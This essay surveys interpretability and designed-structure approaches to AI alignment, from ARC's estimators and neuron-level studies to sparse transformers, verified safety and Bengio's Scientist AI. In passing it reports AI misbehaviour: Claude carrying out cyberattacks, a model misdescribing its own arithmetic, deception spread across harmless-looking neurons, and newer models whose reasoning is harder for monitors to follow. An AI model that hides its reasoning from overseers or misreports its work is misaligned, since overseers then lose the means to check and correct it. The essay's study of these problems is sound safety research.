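The learner switches rules at about 9,100 examples. Until then, it favours the simpler rule even though the other already fits the data better. If the two rules fit equally well, it never switches, because they differ only in simplicity. Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, and it is still a hypothesis that the two favour similar solutions. But the calculation gives a reason to worry that networks could learn the wrong rule through more than bad luck, since a preference for simple solutions is also what makes them generalise well.

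One response is to estimate a model's failure rate from its weights instead of from samples of its behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC, unrelated to Chollet's ARC puzzles) works on this. Its guiding rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC illustrates the rule by considering how many of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose you check 1,000 of them and find that 530 do. Ordinary sampling would give an estimate of 53% for the whole billion. ARC's method assumes that even and odd counts are equally common and that the result for one number is no evidence about another. The 1,000 results therefore change the estimate only for the numbers checked, and the estimate for the whole billion stays almost exactly at 50%.

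For simple networks with random weights, ARC has an estimator of this kind that is more efficient than sampling. Trained networks are harder because training creates structure that violates the estimator's starting assumptions. Researchers have to identify that structure and include it in the estimate, and ARC does not yet fully understand how to do this in even one non-trivial case.

### Restricting how people build things

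The best argument for designed structure comes from computer security. Engineers who need a secure program usually restrict how people may write it so that it is easy to prove safe, instead of trying to prove an arbitrary program safe.

The Collatz problem shows why a programmer might change a program that is hard to analyse. The procedure starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. A program that repeats these steps until it reaches 1 takes only a few lines, but by 2025, when people were using it in this argument, mathematicians had tried and failed for almost 90 years to prove that it always stops. A programmer who needs a program that certainly stops would limit the loop to 1,000 rounds instead of attempting that proof. Proving that the limited program stops takes one sentence,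 but for some numbers it stops before reaching 1 when the original would have got there.

The argument is that if it can be too hard to prove how a few lines of arithmetic behave, nobody should expect to prove anything important about billions of numbers produced by training. People should therefore look for ways of building AI that never create such problems.

The example is weaker than it looks. By 2025, computers had checked every starting number up to 2⁷¹, which covers any program whose input is an ordinary 64-bit number, and engineers often need only a limited guarantee like that. A transformer also always stops, because it has a fixed number of layers and its software limits how much it can write. The difficulty is predicting what its output will do outside the computer. People who write their own code can be sure they planted no backdoor, but they still make mistakes. For example,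 programmers have spent decades fixing websites that execute text typed by a visitor as a command.

ARC gives a more worrying reason why finished weights may resist analysis. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that no efficient procedure can learn more from reading its code than from running it. If a network's weights hid an algorithm in this way, inspecting them would be hopeless. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record structure as it forms. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would scramble an algorithm so thoroughly, so the worst case may be far from the typical one. Like the security engineer, ARC thinks it matters how a system came about, but its plan does not require people to design the system's parts.

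### What is inscrutable about a matrix?

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that mortal humans had to align billions of inscrutable floating-point numbers in matrices. (Aligning an AI means getting it to pursue the goals people want it to pursue.) GPT-3 had 175 billion of these numbers. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* expresses a related regret that the field gave up on a theory of cognition and turned to training enormous networks.

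Steve Byrnes, whose theory of the brain resembles LeCun's design, tried in August 2025 to work out what Yudkowsky's complaint meant. He asked where a better system would keep a fact such as "tyres are usually black". If people write it into the source code, they also have to write in muddy tyres, white tyres and everything else, and the code becomes as unreadable as Cyc at its worst. If the system learns the fact, then people write only the learning algorithm, which can be short and clear. But GPT-3's learning algorithm was short and clear too. Byrnes went through several readings:

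| What the problem might be | What would follow | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices of decimals | A giant graph of causes and effects would be better | "Node 484280985 connects to Node 687664334" is no easier to read |
| The sheer number | A much smaller model would be safe | An adult knows about 20,000 words, and what they know about them won't fit in 175,000 numbers |
| The human readers | Every AGI will be like this, so people should stop until smarter humans exist | Yudkowsky seemed to regard the matrices as a bad choice, not an inevitable one |
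| The state of interpretability | Better tools would solve the problem | This is no longer a complaint about how people build the network |

Others suggested that a system's knowledge of the world may have to be huge and messy, but that the procedure it uses to form beliefs, compare actions and pursue goals could be small enough to understand. People could then check what the system was trying to do without knowing everything it knew. Language models lack this division because they use the same weights to store facts and choose words, whereas LeCun's architecture has a cost module separate from its world model.

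Separating a system's goals from its knowledge gives people less to check, but they can't ignore the knowledge, because goals refer to things in the world. An engineer can define a flat battery by a sensor reading, but "don't harm people" has to refer to the system's own learned concept of a person, which may differ from ours in unusual cases. A readable goal can also lead to strange behaviour if the system's beliefs are strange. For example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips might do almost anything if it believed that it was running in a simulation whose owners would make paperclips in return.

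### Taking the labels off

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that logical and probabilistic models only look more readable than neural networks. A standard teaching example is a small graph in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. Anyone can follow it. But the calculations never use the names, and the same graph could describe something else entirely:

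| Node | Causes | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | Season | Season |
| B | A | Sprinkler | Room temperature |
| C | A | Rain | Exercise |
| D | B, C | Wet pavement | Quality of sleep |
| E | D | Slipperiness | Work done the next day |

If the nodes were labelled only with letters, a reader would have to work out from the data what each one stands for, as researchers must with a neuron. Writing "tree" next to a node doesn't solve this, because the node may also respond to lamp posts. Wentworth even saw an advantage in neural networks, since nobody looks at one and wrongly believes that they understand it.

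The argument is right about a large model that learns its own nodes, because nobody would have time to name a billion of them. But a probabilistic model can still be easier to understand than a neural network. If it needs 5 numbers for a job that takes a network 5,000, it is easier to read, with or without labels. The difference hardly matters if it needs a trillion and the network needs a quadrillion. People also know in advance how a probabilistic model combines its evidence. Researchers would consider it a great success to learn the same about a language model, for example that it carries out a known inference procedure on a giant graph of causes, even if they still didn't understand most of the graph.

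Some large symbolic models stay readable. No single person understands all of a modern game engine or a program that simulates epidemics, but each part has an author, a purpose and documentation. Wentworth's argument doesn't apply to these programs because people wrote them piece by piece. They are good evidence that readable design can work, but they give little reason to think it can cover everything a general intelligence needs to know.

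### Is the network to blame, or the world?

A writer who goes by 1a3orn took the reply further in 2023, arguing that every general intelligence we know of, animal or artificial, consists of a vast number of simple connected units. Systems built on matrix multiplication are among the easiest of these to study, because a researcher can stop, copy and rerun them and read every number. A network of artificial neurons that fired at irregular times, or stored its weights in physical devices, would be much harder to study. On this view, large models are hard to read because they describe everything people write about, and any other model that predicted human text as well as GPT-4 would be equally hard to read.

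In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, published a theorem that supports the same conclusion. Roughly, a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a given level of complexity must itself be about that complex. But the theorem is about the sequences that are hardest to predict, and human text is far from the hardest.

Arithmetic is a good test of 1a3orn's claim because adding 86 and 15 is not a complicated part of the world. A processor does it with a circuit that students can draw, but nobody has fully explained the method Llama learned. Contrary to the claim, most of the difficulty in this case comes from how the model was built. For jokes, friendship or office politics, the complexity of the world probably explains more of the difficulty.

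If interpretability succeeded, researchers would be able to translate a network into a description of the algorithm it runs, and that description would be an explicit design. Anyone who expects interpretability to succeed therefore has to accept that a readable design exists, and it seems odd for them to call the search for one hopeless.

Defenders of networks answer that an explicit equivalent of a network can exist without anyone being able to find it. Any network that uses the common step of replacing negative numbers with zero is exactly equivalent to some decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, though perhaps an astronomically large one. Methods that build decision trees directly might not find that tree even in billions of years. The other side replies that interpretability researchers look for the algorithm the network runs, which is far smaller than an equivalent flow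 chart. They argue that training found this algorithm without understanding the problem, so people who did understand it might find the algorithm with less computation. For decades, programmers wrote rules by hand for judging chess positions, and the rules kept improving until networks overtook them.

This exchange suggests that designing a readable system is possible but slow, which matters when competitors can train a network in months. It also suggests a compromise, which is to train a network, learn how it works, and then rebuild the important parts in readable form. Its appeal depends on how much of the network people can read.

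### Reading one neuron at a time

For several years, most researchers thought single neurons were hopeless to interpret. One neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, but these gave only a poor approximation of the network. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activity with a sparse autoencoder's version usually reduced a language model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

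In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that the field had misread its early evidence, some of which he had helped discover. The neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Other neurons first detected one thing and later detected related things as well. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron incoherent.

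Cammarata counts the positive and negative activity of each neuron separately. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI interpreted about 1.7% of neurons by its loosest measure. He calls his essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

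The most directly relevant result for design comes from the old image network. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. When Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer did. Engineers had introduced those improvements to help deep networks learn, not to make them readable. So architecture can greatly affect readability, and here the readable version performed no worse.

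Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on another Qwen model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. They kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. An AI agent then wrote a short description of each neuron. Using the description alone, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. But the comparison was with random passages, which are fairly easy to rule out when the description is about, for example, Colorado. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and put back activity simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

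A 2.9% rise in loss is also equivalent to a large cut in training compute. If loss falls as *C*^−0.05 with training compute *C*, close to what an early study of language models found, the cut is about 44%. Some of the model's performance therefore depends on the weak activations that the method discards.

Larger models are harder to analyse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed when all were allowed the same 2.9% rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for every token, which is what matters to a person trying to follow the computation, was about 20 times as high in the largest.

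Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output rather than what activates them. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron in Llama activates for both the fourth Gospel's author and John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases. The paper also found that each fact is spread across many neurons, most of which represent something related to it.

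### From neurons to behaviour

Some people doubt that this amounts to understanding. The sceptics cited in *Media Monitor* include Chris Potts of Stanford, who called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. You could know 90% of the words in a foreign contract and still not know what it commits you to. ARC argues that examining a network one neuron at a time is not enough, because a plan to deceive someone would consist of many interacting neurons, each of them perhaps harmless and easy to label. Most of the evidence also comes from open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody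 outside the companies knows whether the methods work on private architectures, though some of them probably do.

Partial understanding is still useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, which worked better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained for the purpose. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in a model. The most telling experiment concerned "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge and then test whether it has. The test scores had fallen as intended, but examining the network suggested that most of the methods studied had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

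The large laboratories have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on immediate safety problems. Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later, ten days after Shone and Dunlap's results. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, attributes it mainly to urgent needs, such as explaining why Claude had carried out cyberattacks on real systems. Full understanding probably won't come soon for anyone whose trust in current models depends on it, though the change doesn't show that it is impossible.

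### A transformer with most of its connections removed

The alternative is to make a network readable from the start. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero throughout training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron connected to only a few others.

The models learned to predict Python code. One task was to close quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The researchers removed everything that the model didn't need for this task and could understand what was left. One neuron detected quotation marks of either kind, and another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head used the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. The model could still do the task with only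 these few parts, and it failed when the researchers removed them.

Across a set of such tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same loss. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, partly because current chips work best on dense matrices. The team also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while leading models have many billions.

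Gao and colleagues followed the security engineer's advice without writing any rules or symbols. They restricted the network's connections and let training determine what it computed. Their result is the clearest evidence that a restriction can make learned structure easier to read, and of how large the drawbacks can be. Cammarata's retrained image network shows that the drawbacks aren't always so large, but image recognition is a much narrower task than language.

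For some jobs, using a readable model sacrifices little accuracy. Amodei mentions mortgage decisions, which the law requires lenders to be able to explain. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that simple, readable models often predict about as well as opaque ones when the data is a short list of clearly defined facts, as in a loan application. A lender can use a table that adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments, but nobody has a similar table for answering arbitrary questions.

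### Proofs about actions

Some researchers would leave the network opaque and require a proof about its behaviour. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a model of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether a proposed action is safe according to the model.

Suppose a network suggests insulin doses. In the world model, each unit might lower a patient's blood sugar by at most 50 points, and the safety rule might be that blood sugar must never fall below 70. If the reading is 180, two units can lower it to 80 at worst, so the verifier allows them. Three units might lower it to 30, so the verifier rejects them. This check works however the network chose the dose, so people need to understand only the world model, the rule and the verifier, all of which are explicit structure.

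The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If the patient has just been running, a unit of insulin may lower blood sugar by more than 50 points, so a dose could be dangerous despite a valid proof that it is safe. The danger from an insulin pump can at least be measured. Nobody can state precisely what it means for an AI system to give honest advice or leave a democracy intact, and nobody has a model of society that could predict whether an action would do either.

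Researchers can also try to prove properties of the network itself. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did this for networks of 300 neurons that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They also showed that the general problem belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient solution, so the approach will not simply extend to billions of neurons.

However, proving things about ordinary software is becoming much easier. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models are making it feasible on a much larger scale, and a model that can help produce 17 million lines of checked mathematics should be able to help verify a bank's payment system. This makes the security engineer's approach more practical than it was in 2022, at least for the software around a model, though deciding what to prove is not getting easier.

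### Bengio's Scientist AI

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, proposed "Scientist AI", a system designed to understand rather than act. It would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. One use would be as a safeguard that estimates how likely another system's proposed action is to cause harm.

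The important feature is that it would not rely on its favourite theory. Suppose there are three explanations of a situation:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 1% | 0.3% |
| C | 10% | 50% | 5% |

The most likely theory predicts no harm, but the overall chance of harm is 5.3%. A guard with a 1% limit would block the action, while an ordinary network that had settled on theory A would allow it. As with the two rules for refusing dangerous requests, the network's training data might not reveal the problem.

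Bengio wants the theories to be as readable as possible, so that people could examine a theory and decide whether to take it seriously. But neural networks would still generate the theories and estimate their probabilities, because there are far too many possible theories to list. The part of the system that is hard to analyse would then be a predictor, which in principle would have no goals that could lead it to deceive people. Two of the main uncertainties are whether training can produce such a predictor and whether people would keep it free of goals. A company could easily turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would work best. Bengio's 2025 paper presented a research plan, so it is not known how much the design would reduce performance.

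### Reasoning in text and in vectors

Designed parts can also make a system harder to follow. A language model with a chain of thought has to pass its intermediate results through words, which people can read. Words carry much less information than the vectors inside the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, each written token is one of about 128,000 options, so it carries at most 17 bits, while an internal vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each could hold up to 65,536 bits.

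Several proposed improvements remove the readable text in which language models reason. In December 2024 researchers at Meta described a language model that feeds its last internal vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. The small recursive networks that did well on ARC puzzles also revise a hidden state, and a JEPA plans by predicting vectors. An engineer could name every module in LeCun's architecture and still have no idea what the world model had just passed to the actor. A language model's written reasoning is readable even though nobody designed a module to produce it.

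Those notes are not a complete record. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when it had added the numbers a different way, and a model can leave out anything it doesn't need to write down. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that language models keep a small set of internal concepts that they could put into words, on top of much more automatic processing. They used a tool that detects these concepts to find reasoning that never appeared in the output.

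The reasoning that models write out is also becoming less informative without any change of architecture. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A developer who wants to keep this form of readability may therefore have to give up some performance, though probably far less than Gao and colleagues did with their sparse network.
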